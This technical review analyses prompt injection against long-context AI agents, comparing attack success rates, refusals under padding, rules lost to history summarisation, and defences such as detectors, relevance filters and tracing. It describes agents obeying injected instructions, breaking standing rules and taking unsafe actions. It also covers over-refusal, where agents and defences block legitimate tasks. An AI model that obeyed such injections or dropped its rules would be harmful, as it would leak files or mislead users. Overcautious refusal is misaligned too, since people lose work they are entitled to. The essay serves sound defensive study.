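These results come from a single fixed injection text, and better wording can change them. Guo and colleagues trained a small model to write injections for GPT-4o, then used it against GPT-5.4 without further training. Its injections succeeded in 33.3% of 30 cases, while three standard texts failed every time, even when placed in the same positions. The near-zero attack success rates for other models may also understate their vulnerability.

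Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 gives results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that allows attackers repeated attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases on one attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts. The rates within 15 attempts were 2.6% for Mythos 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The reported 2.0% for Opus 5 is lower, which suggests that the successes cluster in a few vulnerable cases, although rounding could explain part of the gap. A supplier who can upload many files over several months is closer to an attacker with 15 attempts than to one with a single attempt.

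The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an ASR of 0% for browser agents across 129 scenarios from the same system card. If each scenario is an independent trial, a true rate of up to about 2% could still produce no successes. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again in the models Anthropic released in September.

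OpenAI updated its figures for GPT-5.6 in August. Direct attacks, which come from the user, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on Sol. On two other versions of the model, Terra and Luna, they succeeded in 3.32% and 2.94% of attempts.

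These developer figures are all averages over scenarios and don't separate short inputs from long ones. A model could therefore have the same score whether its failures were spread evenly across input lengths or concentrated in the longest inputs.

GPT-5.6 has now been through four quite different tests:

| Test | Set-up | Success against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| LongPIBench | A message in a long document, aimed at the rating, decision or summary the user asked for | 61% (8% with no attack) |
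| Guo and colleagues | One fixed text in a file, message or web page, aimed at an unauthorised action | 0.0% to 0.6% |
| OpenAI's indirect tests | Instructions hidden in content that agents process | 3.77% (Sol) |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 15 attempts per case | 20.0% (Sol) |

LongPIBench was designed to test long documents, but its 61% for GPT-5.6 can't be attributed to length alone. It has no short version of its tests for GPT-5.6, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of the attack. Guo and colleagues also used long tasks, some with the files of five separate coding jobs, and GPT-5.6 almost never obeyed the injected instructions.

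The role label on the document could explain some of the gap. For the GPT models, Liu and colleagues put the task in the system message and the untrusted document in the user's message, where legitimate requests normally appear. When Guo and colleagues added their injection to the end of the user's own message, GPT-5.4 carried it out every time for four of the seven coding goals. For one of those four, copying a sensitive system file, the injection succeeded in 17% of runs when it was in a README and 5% or fewer when it was in code or data files. The label can't explain the whole gap, though, because Liu and colleagues report that their attack also worked when the document arrived as a tool result.

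The attacker's aim is probably the larger difference. A request to send private files or change a payment has nothing to do with the user's task, so a model can recognise it as out of place. A request for a high rating, in a document the model has to rate, is much closer to the user's task, and the authority attack supplies reasons for it. If this is right, a frontier model would probably refuse to send the manager's folder to an outside address, however long the folder is. The same model might still follow an instruction in the brochure, supposedly from the purchasing department, to describe the supplier as reliable.

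## Whether the agent's own instructions and refusals hold

Suppose the purchasing manager's agent read a company policy at the start of its session that supplier contracts must not leave the company without the legal department's approval. This is a standing rule, an instruction that applies to the whole session. Three later events test the agent in different ways.

| What happens | What the agent should do | What it relies on |
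|---|---|---|
| The manager asks it to email the contract to an outside consultant | Keep to the standing rule | The rule itself, which must still be in the context |
| The manager has missed the deadline and asks it to backdate the notice letter | Refuse a harmful request | Training on what counts as harmful |
| The product brochure tells AI readers to send the folder to an outside address | Ignore an injected instruction | Recognising that the user did not ask for this |

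An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. An agent that forgets the rule may email the contract to the consultant, since that is an ordinary request, but still refuse to backdate the letter. An agent that refuses to backdate the letter may still follow the instruction in the brochure, because sending files is not harmful in itself. And an agent that ignores all instructions in the documents may backdate the letter, because that request comes from its user.

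### Refusals after 200,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested whether padding changes how often agents refuse. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks (such as fraud and disinformation) and benign tasks that agents attempt with simulated tools. Each of its 44 public tasks comes in four versions. They chose the easiest, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call, so that failures would come more from the padding than from the task.

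The padding was random tokens, fiction, articles on a subject related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks with a note to ignore them. It came before or after the task. The table shows results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Longest padding | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 800,000 | About 5% without padding, nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens, lower again at 800,000 | 80% without padding, 40% at 200,000 |
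| Grok 4 Fast | 200,000 | About 80% without padding, 10% or 40% at 200,000 | Zero at 200,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Close to its 128,000-token window | Slightly lower up to 50,000, then a jump near the limit | Down 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 150,000 | Very high at every length | Stable up to 10,000, not tested beyond |

Grok has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. According to the abstract, its refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10%, but the results section describes the rate at 200,000 tokens as half the original, which would be about 40%. The difference matters less than it seems, because at that length Grok could no longer complete even benign tasks, so it also couldn't carry out the requests it no longer refused.

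GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third. A rough calculation shows how much of this came from refusals:

harmful score ≈ share of tasks not refused × average score on those tasks

The share of tasks the agent did not refuse fell from 95% to 60%, which alone would reduce the score to 63% of its original value. If the agent's ability also halved, as it did on benign tasks, the score would fall to 32%, close to the reported third. Lost ability therefore explains more of the fall in score than refusals do. This calculation ignores partial credit that agents could earn before refusing.

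Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the additional refusals, and Grok refused some benign tasks too. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found a similar effect with harmless questions about an invented world, where refusals to answer rose from 0% to between 79% and 90% near the longest inputs a model could handle.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is the more worrying case. Up to 50,000 tokens, it refused slightly less often and scored slightly higher on harmful tasks, so padding may have made the agent more dangerous in that range.

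In both models the researchers compared, padding did more damage when it came after the task than before it. That is also the more realistic arrangement for the manager's agent, since files arrive after the request. The kind of padding also mattered for GPT-4.1-nano, which scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction and lowest when it described other tasks.

GPT-4.1-nano refused roughly 2 of 44 tasks without padding and 18 with it, an increase too large to be chance. But the study covers only four models, all now old and none from Anthropic. Some refusals may have come from filters run by the companies hosting the models.

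### Refusals in newer models

Most newer models still refuse an explicit harmful request in a long text. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, inserted 100 such requests word for word into books, then asked 15 models to describe the procedure in the inserted text. On average, the models avoided full compliance in 100% of cases with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. GPT-5.2 and two Claude 4.5 models stayed at 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000. Without Gemini 3 Flash, the average at 64,000 tokens would be 97%. Models did much worse when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered pieces of text.

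These figures count every response short of full compliance as safe, even when the model overlooked the request. At 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-20b was safe in 99% of cases, but it correctly handled only 75% of harmless requests hidden in the same way.

A hostile user can get some models to act unsafely more often over a long conversation than in a single turn. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) simulated users who adapted each message to the agent's last response, in conversations averaging 14.7 turns. The share of conversations with an unsafe action rose from 0% after one turn to 2% over the full conversation for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 12% to 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

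Some increase is inevitable, because every turn gives the user another attempt. The user's tactics also matter, since Haiku's rate fell from 41% to 25% when the simulated user could not see the agent's responses. The experiment therefore measures how well the agent resists repeated pressure more than it measures the effect of a long context. A low rate of unsafe actions can also come from excessive caution. Opus 4.6 completed only 72% of legitimate tasks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

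### Rules that models can recite but do not follow

An agent can stop following a standing rule that is still in its context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had agents read eight formatting rules in a policy file and then work through a software fault for up to 25 turns, with contexts reaching about 35,000 tokens. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included a required incident number every time.

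Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade while requirements persist. The rule about contracts is a prohibition, so it would be at risk, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. At turn 25, Mistral still obeyed the bans on the word "however" and on the first person in at least 97% of runs. Most of the decline in compliance came from the bans on bullet points and code blocks, which are natural to use in the incident report the agent had to write. Qwen 3.5 often left out a required closing tag, and Gemma 4 31B obeyed almost every rule at every depth. Once an agent has used bullet points, seeing them in its earlier answers may also encourage it to use more.

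Forgetting doesn't explain all such failures. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with fixed limits, then pressed them over several turns to make their proposals more novel or more rigorous. When asked, the models restated the limits with 97.3% accuracy. But the share of proposals that departed from a limit the model had just restated correctly ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With a stricter AI judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Most departures stretched a limit rather than plainly breaking it. The conversations were short, so the cause was probably the user's pressure rather than length. Asking an agent to repeat its rules is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow them.

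### Rules that disappear from the history

Software that shortens an agent's history can remove a rule altogether. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, starts from the text that the model actually receives just before it acts. Every trusted rule that applies should be in that text, should forbid everything the original forbade, and should still refer to the same people, objects and conditions. The paper calls this policy-carriage integrity and describes three ways to lose it:

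- Eviction: the rule about contracts is gone.
- Semantic weakening: a summary turns it into "take care when sharing contracts", which permits more than the original.
- Misbinding: a rule about "this supplier" survives, but "this supplier" now seems to mean a different one.

To see when this happens, Santos-Grueiro took records of real agent runs and inserted a rule, either in a protected position, such as the system prompt, or as an ordinary early message. The records covered customer service tasks in the agent framework AutoGen and programming tasks in OpenHands. He then varied the pressure on the available space:

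pressure = tokens of ordinary material ÷ tokens of space available for it

The table shows how often the rule survived intact.

| Method of shortening | Position of the rule | Pressure 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | Ordinary message | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keeps start and end | Ordinary message | 43% | 26% | 15% | 1% | 0% |
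| OpenHands, drops old messages | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, drops old messages | Ordinary message | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summarises | Ordinary message | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rules in ordinary messages usually disappeared once space ran out, but protected rules always remained. In the summarising version, the rule remained in a weakened form. These results don't show how often agents lose rules in practice, because the experiment created the shortage of space. Pressure in the original records never exceeded 0.113.

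The proposed remedy is to check before each action whether the exact text of every applicable rule fits, then insert it all if it does and stop if it doesn't. In 48 test cases with limited space, the agent continued with an incomplete set of rules in 25 cases when this check was left out. With the check, it stopped in all 25. Santos-Grueiro also describes a more elaborate design, ControlCapsule, which tracks where each rule came from and checks proposed actions against the rules in separate software, but it showed no measured advantage over the simpler method.

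The study gives mixed evidence on whether losing a rule leads to unsafe behaviour. In supplementary runs without the rule, GLM, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models sometimes proposed forbidden document disclosures, although Santos-Grueiro does not treat this as proof that the missing rule was the cause. In a stricter test of 90 runs with five models, no agent proposed a forbidden action. But the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of those runs, and no failures in 20 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The tool descriptions also hinted at the policy, and the final request never asked for anything forbidden.

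In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran the harder test, in which the user asked for the forbidden action. The agent first saw a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and then did some routine work. A model summarised the history before the user made the request. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent broke the rule, with 27 runs per cell.

| Agent | No rule given | Rule visible | After a summary |
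|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |

Chen checked the summaries for five models. Agents using these models never broke a rule that the summary kept, but they broke omitted rules 38% of the time. The quality of the summary mattered more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. Reinserting the rule after each summary, which added about 47 tokens, brought violations back to zero. Rules in the system message were never lost.

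The tests used deliberately short summaries. In a separate comparison, the violation rate across models was 7% with summaries of up to 300 words and 28% with a limit of 15 words. The "rule visible" results also come from short histories. In one check, GLM-5.1 never broke a visible rule in a context of 5,900 tokens, but that is weak evidence of how it would behave with a folder of 128,000 tokens.

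Chen's results are also the most direct evidence that an agent can stop following its standing rules but keep its refusals. Summaries raised violations by 50 points for company-specific rules, such as spending limits, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. Models tend to refuse to break those norms even without a stated rule. After a bad summary, the manager's agent would therefore be much more likely to email the contract to the consultant than to backdate the letter.

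### What carries over to injected instructions

Refusal rates are a poor guide to how well an agent resists injection, because refusal depends mainly on the content of a request and resistance depends on its source. A request to send a folder is normal from the manager but an attack when it comes from a brochure. When GPT-5.4 resisted an injection in tests by Guo and colleagues, it usually ignored the instruction rather than refusing it. Asif and colleagues also report that agents that withstand gradual pressure from a user can still be vulnerable to content from their tools.

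An agent can also refuse more often as the context grows without getting better at resisting attacks. If it refuses everything after 200,000 tokens, it won't send the folder, but it won't give the manager the notice period either. The attack success rate would fall even if the agent hadn't recognised the attack. The task descriptions in *When Refusals Fail* come closest to injected instructions, but they arrived with a note telling the agent to ignore them, and the score covered only the user's task.

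The results on lost rules apply better to injections. If the agent mistakes the brochure line for a legitimate request, the rule about contracts should still stop it from sending the folder. Once a summary has dropped that rule, the agent has to recognise the injection on its own. A summary could also drop a rule against acting on requests in documents if that rule reached the agent in an ordinary message. Resistance learned in training should survive a summary much better, as Chen's safety norms did.

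No one yet knows how much a lost rule helps an attacker. Chen's agents broke their rules when a user directly asked them to, and an agent may be less willing to do so when the request appears in the text of a brochure. Santos-Grueiro treats the loss of a rule as a separate problem from prompt injection because it can happen in a folder that contains no hostile text.

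## How defences against injection behave as documents grow

A company that lets the purchasing manager's agent read supplier files will probably add protection against lines like the one in the brochure. Four kinds of defence are common, and longer documents could weaken each in a different way.

| Defence | What it does with the folder | Why length might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder or repeated instruction | Adds a warning about orders in documents, or states the manager's question again after the files | The added words make up a smaller part of the context |
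| Training | Teaches the model to ignore orders in text labelled as data | The folder may be far longer than the training examples |
| Detector | Checks the files for injected instructions and raises an alarm | More text gives more chances of a false alarm |
| Relevance filter | Passes on only the sentences that bear on the question | The filter has to choose among many more sentences |

### Reminders and repeated instructions

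Phan and colleagues ran several defences on their paired short and long texts. One puts a reminder before the text telling the model not to follow instructions in the data. Another sets the data apart with special marks. A third, often called the sandwich, repeats the user's question after the text. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over five fixed attacks, first on short texts and then on long ones.

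| Model | No defence | Reminder | Marked data | Question repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87% → 87% | 90% → 85% | 74% → 62% | 62% → 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% → 76% | 43% → 81% | 57% → 58% | 29% → 25% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% → 73% | 71% → 71% | 61% → 52% | 33% → 28% |

The reminder clearly weakened with length on only one model, Llama 3.1 70B. On the other two, it hardly worked even on short texts, so it could not weaken much further. On Llama 3.1 70B, the ASR rose with length by 24 to 66 points on four of the five attacks, and the fifth already succeeded 93% of the time on short texts. A more general warning about malicious content also weakened on this model, with the ASR rising from 51% to 80%.

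Phan and colleagues say that the longer text dilutes these warnings. But it dilutes the injection too, so that alone doesn't explain why the injection became stronger relative to the warnings. Distance may explain more, because the reminder gets farther from the start of the answer as the text grows, while the repeated question stays right next to it. This fits the results for the repeated question, whose average ASR fell by 4 to 9 points on long texts. However, the experiment didn't include a reminder placed after the text, so the effects of the reminder's position and wording can't be separated.

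The defence of repeating the question also has exceptions. On Llama 3.1 70B, attacks that fake the end of a conversation turn succeeded against it in 16% of short texts and 33% of long ones.

Prompts of this kind made almost no difference at any length in LongPIBench. Liu and colleagues tested a warning, delimiters around the document and a repeated instruction against their authority attack. When the model read only a paper's abstract, between 90% and 93% of attacks succeeded with these defences, compared with 92% without a defence. The attacker's aim probably matters. Phan and colleagues' injections mostly ask for something unrelated to the question, so repeating the question returns the model to its task. The authority attack gives a rating that supposedly comes from the conference organisers, and repeating "rate this paper" doesn't rule out that rating.

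### Training the model to ignore embedded orders

MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers further trained on pairs of responses, rewarding the one that followed the user's instruction over the one that followed an injected instruction. It also has a separate input slot for untrusted text. Liu and colleagues list an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% or 1% for it on three older benchmarks with short inputs.

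The length test on papers also covers PromptLocate, which runs after a detector called DataSentinel. DataSentinel checks whether the document contains an attack, PromptLocate marks the hostile passage, software deletes it, and the model reads the rest.

| Input | No defence | Instruction repeated | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 90% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 93% | 19% | 2% |
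| Full paper, according to the length test | 98% | 96% | 45% | 78% |
| Full paper, according to the results by task | 100% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

The third row repeats the averages over all four tasks, while the last row comes from the paper-review task itself. If the last row is correct, the two working defences did even worse on full papers than the length test suggests. With 100 papers, chance can't explain either increase.

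It is less certain that length caused these results, because Liu and colleagues also changed the task's wording for the shortened papers, asking the model to judge only the sections supplied. They did not identify a mechanism but suggest two possibilities. The extra text may dilute the signal the defence relies on, or the injection's influence may depend on its position relative to the user's instruction.

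The other tasks suggest that something besides length is involved, so shortening documents may not fix the problem. MetaSecAlign 8B also failed on every synthetic résumé, even though résumés are normally much shorter than papers. On email threads, its ASR was only 40%. On real résumés, the attack succeeded every time against MetaSecAlign 8B but only 42% of the time against the undefended model, although MetaSecAlign approved just 3% of candidates when there was no attack.

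The size of these gains is also uncertain because the same model has different undefended ASRs in two comparisons. Its ASR is 97% for email and 94% for code review in the defence comparison, but 70% and 87% in the main comparison of attacks. The higher figures match those of another model, Qwen3-8B. MetaSecAlign may therefore have lowered the email ASR to 40% from 70%, a drop of 30 points rather than 57.

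Liu and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to the stronger 70B version. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, tested that version on agent tasks with contexts of up to 8,192 tokens. It resisted every injection that demanded immediate action, but carried out 11.8% of those meant to take effect only after a later user message, compared with about 27% for the undefended model. All of its failures happened at the later message, when the hostile text was part of the conversation history rather than a new tool result. An agent that opens fifteen files accumulates a lot of this history. Neither study shows how the 70B version handles a very long document.

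### Detectors and false alarms

A detector can flag a clean document or miss an attack. Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors on long documents. The table averages results for six of them over the four tasks.

| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 83% | 4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 71% | 1% |
| Attention Tracker | 36% | 11% |
| PIShield | 0% | 44% |
| Prompt Guard | 1% | 60% |
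| DeBERTa-based detector | 0% | 100% |

Most of these detectors would be useless to the manager because they would either block nearly every folder or let nearly every attack through. The exception is PIShield, which flagged no clean documents and missed only 13% of attacks in code reviews, though it missed 85% in emails. Liu and colleagues did not run the detectors on short versions of the same documents, so the table alone can't show that length caused the failures.

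Simple arithmetic shows how length could do it. A common approach is to cut a document into segments, check each one separately and raise an alarm if any segment looks hostile. If each clean segment has a chance *p* of setting off the detector, and the segments are independent, then for *N* segments

chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose *p* is 1% and each segment has 1,000 tokens. The original contracts folder has 8 segments and a false-alarm rate of about 8%. The folder with 128,000 tokens has 128 segments and a rate of about 72%, even though the detector is the same. To keep the larger folder's rate at 5%, *p* would have to be about 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

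The effect of a false alarm depends on how the system responds. If the agent rejects the whole folder, the manager loses the answer in most cases. If software deletes only the flagged segment, the larger folder loses 1.3 clean segments on average, and the chance that the notice clause is in one of them is still 1%. But contracts contain many instructions, so a detector might wrongly flag the text the manager needs more often than other text.

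When Liu and colleagues split the LongPIBench documents into smaller segments, detectors missed fewer attacks but raised more false alarms. No segment size balanced the two well for any detector. Liu and colleagues conclude that segmentation alone doesn't make existing detectors work on long inputs. But the formula predicts the same pattern for any detector whose threshold stays fixed as the number of segments rises. A stricter threshold might have given a better balance.

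Szczepaniak and colleagues tested this with DeFuse, a small classifier for injections that wait for a later event. It scores overlapping 15-word windows and gives the document the highest window score. The researchers varied document length from 20 to 2,000 words, with 500 clean and 500 attacked documents at each length. In the table, separation is the chance that a random attacked document scores higher than a random clean one.

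| Words | Windows in a clean document | Separation | Clean documents flagged at the default threshold | Clean documents flagged if every attack must be caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 100.0% | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 18 | 99.99% | 30.6% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 98 | 99.96% | 85.6% | 5.6% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 99.78% | 100% | 29.6% |

At the default threshold, DeFuse flagged every clean 2,000-word document, but it gave nearly all attacked documents higher scores than clean ones. With a threshold high enough to flag none of the 500 clean documents, it caught 96.8% of the attacks at that length. Most of the apparent failure therefore comes from using one threshold for all lengths.

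The windows are not independent, since neighbours share ten of their fifteen words and tend to be wrong together. Starting from the rate for 20-word documents, the formula predicts false alarms in 45% of 100-word documents and 96% of 500-word ones, while the observed rates were 31% and 86%. The formula somewhat overestimates the false-alarm rate for overlapping windows, but it correctly predicts that the rate rises with document length.

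For the same reason, a threshold chosen on one kind of document can produce far more false alarms on another. Szczepaniak and colleagues set theirs on company emails, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The rate stayed between 5.5% and 8.5% on 100-word excerpts from other sources. On full documents, it rose to 46% for Wikipedia articles and 84% for government reports, which had a median length of 6,690 words.

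These results are better evidence about the effect of thresholds than about how well DeFuse protects agents, because the attacks in the length test came from the same generator as its training data. When attacks used wording it had not seen, DeFuse caught 88% of them in 100-word documents, with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. Nobody has tested it against an attacker who rewrites the text to avoid detection. The threshold also mattered a lot in live agent tasks. When Szczepaniak and colleagues allowed 5% false alarms, DeFuse cut the attack success rate from 34.3% to 3.0%, but with a much stricter false-alarm limit it cut the rate only to 25.8%.

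Defences that try to locate and delete an injection can fail even when they flag the attacked document. In LongPIBench, DataSentinel flagged every attacked paper, so the 56% of attacks that succeeded against the PromptLocate pipeline must have survived its attempt to find and delete the injected text. DataSentinel also flagged every clean paper, so PromptLocate would search those for text to delete as well.

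### Keeping only what is relevant

MINE, the defence that Phan and colleagues propose, selects the sentences most relevant to the user's question and gives the model only those, without trying to detect attacks. Asking a model to recite the relevant passages before answering is similar, but the reciting model can obey an injection. MINE selects sentences with an embedding model, which doesn't follow instructions.

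The method first splits the text into spans of at least 50 characters. It then looks for a set of spans that is close to the question in meaning and whose members are also close to each other:

score = −½ × ln(1 − *s*²) − 0.4 × *V*

Here *s* is the similarity between the question and the average of the chosen spans, and *V* is the average squared distance of the spans from that average. The first term rewards relevance and the second penalises a scattered selection.

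Suppose two sentences about notice each have a similarity of 0.8 to the manager's question and 0.64 to each other. Together they have *s* = 0.88 and *V* = 0.19, which gives a score of 0.68. Adding the brochure line, which has a similarity of 0.1 to the question and 0.08 to the two sentences, makes the set worse, because *s* falls to 0.79, *V* rises to 0.57 and the score drops to 0.27.

Checking every possible set would take too long, so MINE gives each span a weight and adjusts all the weights in 20 small steps to raise the score. It keeps the highest-weighted spans (5 from a short text, 40 from a long one), puts the most relevant first, and prompts the model to answer only from them.

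On short texts with Llama 3.2 3B, the penalty for scattered selections reduced the attack success rate from 12.0% to 0.5%. Ranking the spans only by similarity to the question gave an attack success rate of 7.6% on Llama 3.1 70B and fewer correct answers.

Longer texts did little harm when the attacks were fixed. With MINE, the average attack success rate was about 0.5% on short texts for all three models and between 0.4% and 1.6% on long ones. The share of correct answers fell by 3 to 4 percentage points.

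Results for RAGDefender, a filter that groups similar passages without considering the question, show why relevance matters. With the filter on Llama 3.1 70B, the attack success rate rose from 52% on short texts to 81% on long ones. The filter kept the rate at 1% or less on a separate benchmark of short tool outputs, where the injection was the only item that didn't belong.

An attacker who knows how the filter works can make hostile text look relevant. Phan and colleagues wrote an attack for this purpose, which puts such text in two places. The table gives results on Llama 3.1 70B, again with short texts first. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's task hidden, to check whether the documents alone produce the same behaviour. The trained detector finds injected instructions and removes them.

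| Defence | ASR | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% → 98.9% | 13.7% → 2.9% |
| Reminder | 61.1% → 98.3% | 40.1% → 2.7% |
| Question repeated | 16.3% → 39.8% | 80.0% → 58.5% |
| MELON | 16.6% → 8.7% | 9.8% → 0.9% |
| Trained detector | 0% → 0% | 6.2% → 23.2% |
| MINE | 4.8% → 23.2% | 85.5% → 65.1% |

The attack success rate (ASR) against MINE rose almost fivefold as documents grew longer. One likely reason is that MINE keeps eight times as many spans from a long text, so a hostile span only has to rank in the top 40 instead of the top 5. The number of competing spans also grows, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Phan and colleagues call MINE the only usable defence under this attack, but repeating the question came fairly close on long texts. However, the attacker designed the text to beat MINE, and an attack designed to beat the repeated question would probably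 succeed against it more than 39.8% of the time.

The forged amendment would pass any relevance filter, probably with one of the highest weights in the folder.

### Tracing an answer back to its source

Tracing starts from the model's output and works backwards. AttnTrace, which Wang and colleagues built on attention weights, takes these steps:

1. It splits the context into passages of about 100 words.
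2. It picks 40% of the passages at random and feeds them to a model together with the finished output.
3. For each passage, it averages the attention that the output pays to the five tokens with the most weight.
4. It repeats this with 30 random selections and averages the scores.
5. It reports the passages with the highest scores.

Using only five tokens per passage avoids the noise in the other weights. If several passages push the model towards the same output, they share the attention, so each looks less important than it is. The random selections reduce this problem because a smaller selection usually contains fewer of these passages.

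On three datasets with contexts averaging 10,600 to 18,400 words, between 96% and 99% of the passages AttnTrace reported contained injected text. In a related test, deleting the reported passages cut the attack success rate from 77% to 1%. The method also works on false evidence. When falsehoods were planted among 50 retrieved passages, deletion cut the attack success rate from 49% to 4%, about the same as with no attack.

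In the manager's case, software could hold the agent's request to send the folder and trace which text led to it. If that was the brochure line, a detector would need to check only a few hundred words. In tests, the detector DataSentinel flagged every clean long context when it read the whole text, but at most 6% when it read only the three passages selected by the tracing tool AttnTrace. However, it then missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type. These results are more direct evidence than LongPIBench offers that long inputs cause many of DataSentinel's false alarms.

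The time needed for tracing seems to grow faster than the text. AttnTrace took 19 seconds for contexts of about 10,600 words and 44 seconds for contexts of about 18,400, so the time more than doubled while the text grew by about three quarters. Running the random selections in parallel could reduce the time, but a folder of several hundred thousand tokens is far longer than the contexts in these tests. The attention weights of closed models such as GPT-5 aren't available, so AttnTrace has to use a small open model instead.

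A trace also shows only which passages influenced an output, so someone still has to notice when an answer is wrong. AttnTrace should point to the forged amendment if the agent answers "180 days" and to the genuine clause if it answers "90 days".

### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

Another approach limits the damage if a hostile document misleads a model. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, divides the agent's work between two models. One receives the manager's request but never the documents, and writes a short program to find the contract, extract the notice period and report it. The other reads the documents but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every action against a set of rules.

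The brochure line would reach only the model that reads documents, and that model cannot send anything. If the program did include an email, a rule could forbid sending it to any address that came from a supplier's file.

LongPIBench did not include designs of this kind, so the effect of length has to be inferred from how they work. The rule about email addresses should hold equally well in a folder of 8,000 tokens and one of 800,000, because the software that enforces it doesn't weigh the rule against the rest of the text. This is an advantage over every defence that relies on a model's attention.

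Longer inputs could still cause other problems. The model that reads the documents can miss the notice clause, accept the forged amendment or write a biased summary, just as an ordinary agent can, because the design restricts where the model's answer can go but doesn't ensure that the answer is true. With more files, values from trusted and untrusted sources are also more likely to mix, so the software would have to block more actions or ask the manager for approval more often. After approving thirty harmless requests, the manager may not read the next one carefully.

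Planning is also harder when the right action depends on the documents. If the manager says, "Give notice in whatever way the contract requires," the agent can't know whether to write an email or a letter until it has read the contract, so it has to let a document influence what it does.

In a survey of defences, Wang and colleagues tested eight on tasks in which the agent has to act on what it finds. None combined strong protection, usefulness and speed. Defences that control the agent's actions could enforce strict limits, but they either cost up to three times as much to run or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

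### Protection that discards the evidence

A defence that deleted the whole folder would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, but it would leave the agent with no documents to use. The same survey argues that many defences look effective in existing tests because they suppress text from the environment and those tests rarely require the agent to use that text.

In tests by Phan and colleagues, MELON cut the average ASR of fixed attacks on Llama 3.1 70B from 70% to 14% on short texts, but the model gave fewer correct answers than with no defence (30%, compared with 39%). The trained detector stopped every attack in the main tests. When the injection imitated a natural change of subject, however, the same model with this detector answered only 4% of questions correctly on short texts and 20% on long ones. The detector had apparently removed the answer along with the attack. In a longer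 text, the answer is more likely to be some distance from the injection, which may be why more of the evidence survived.

PromptLocate also discards a lot of clean text. AttnTrace tested it on contexts of about 11,200 words, where it marked an average of 1,173 tokens as hostile. Of these, 93% were clean, so it wrongly marked roughly 7% of the context. If these mistakes were spread evenly, the notice clause would have about a 1 in 14 chance of being wrongly marked.

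MINE did much better on this measure. On short texts without an attack, Llama 3.1 70B answered 92.2% of questions correctly with the filter and 92.5% without it. But each question about the long texts could be answered from a single sentence, so a filter that keeps the most relevant sentences is bound to do well on them.

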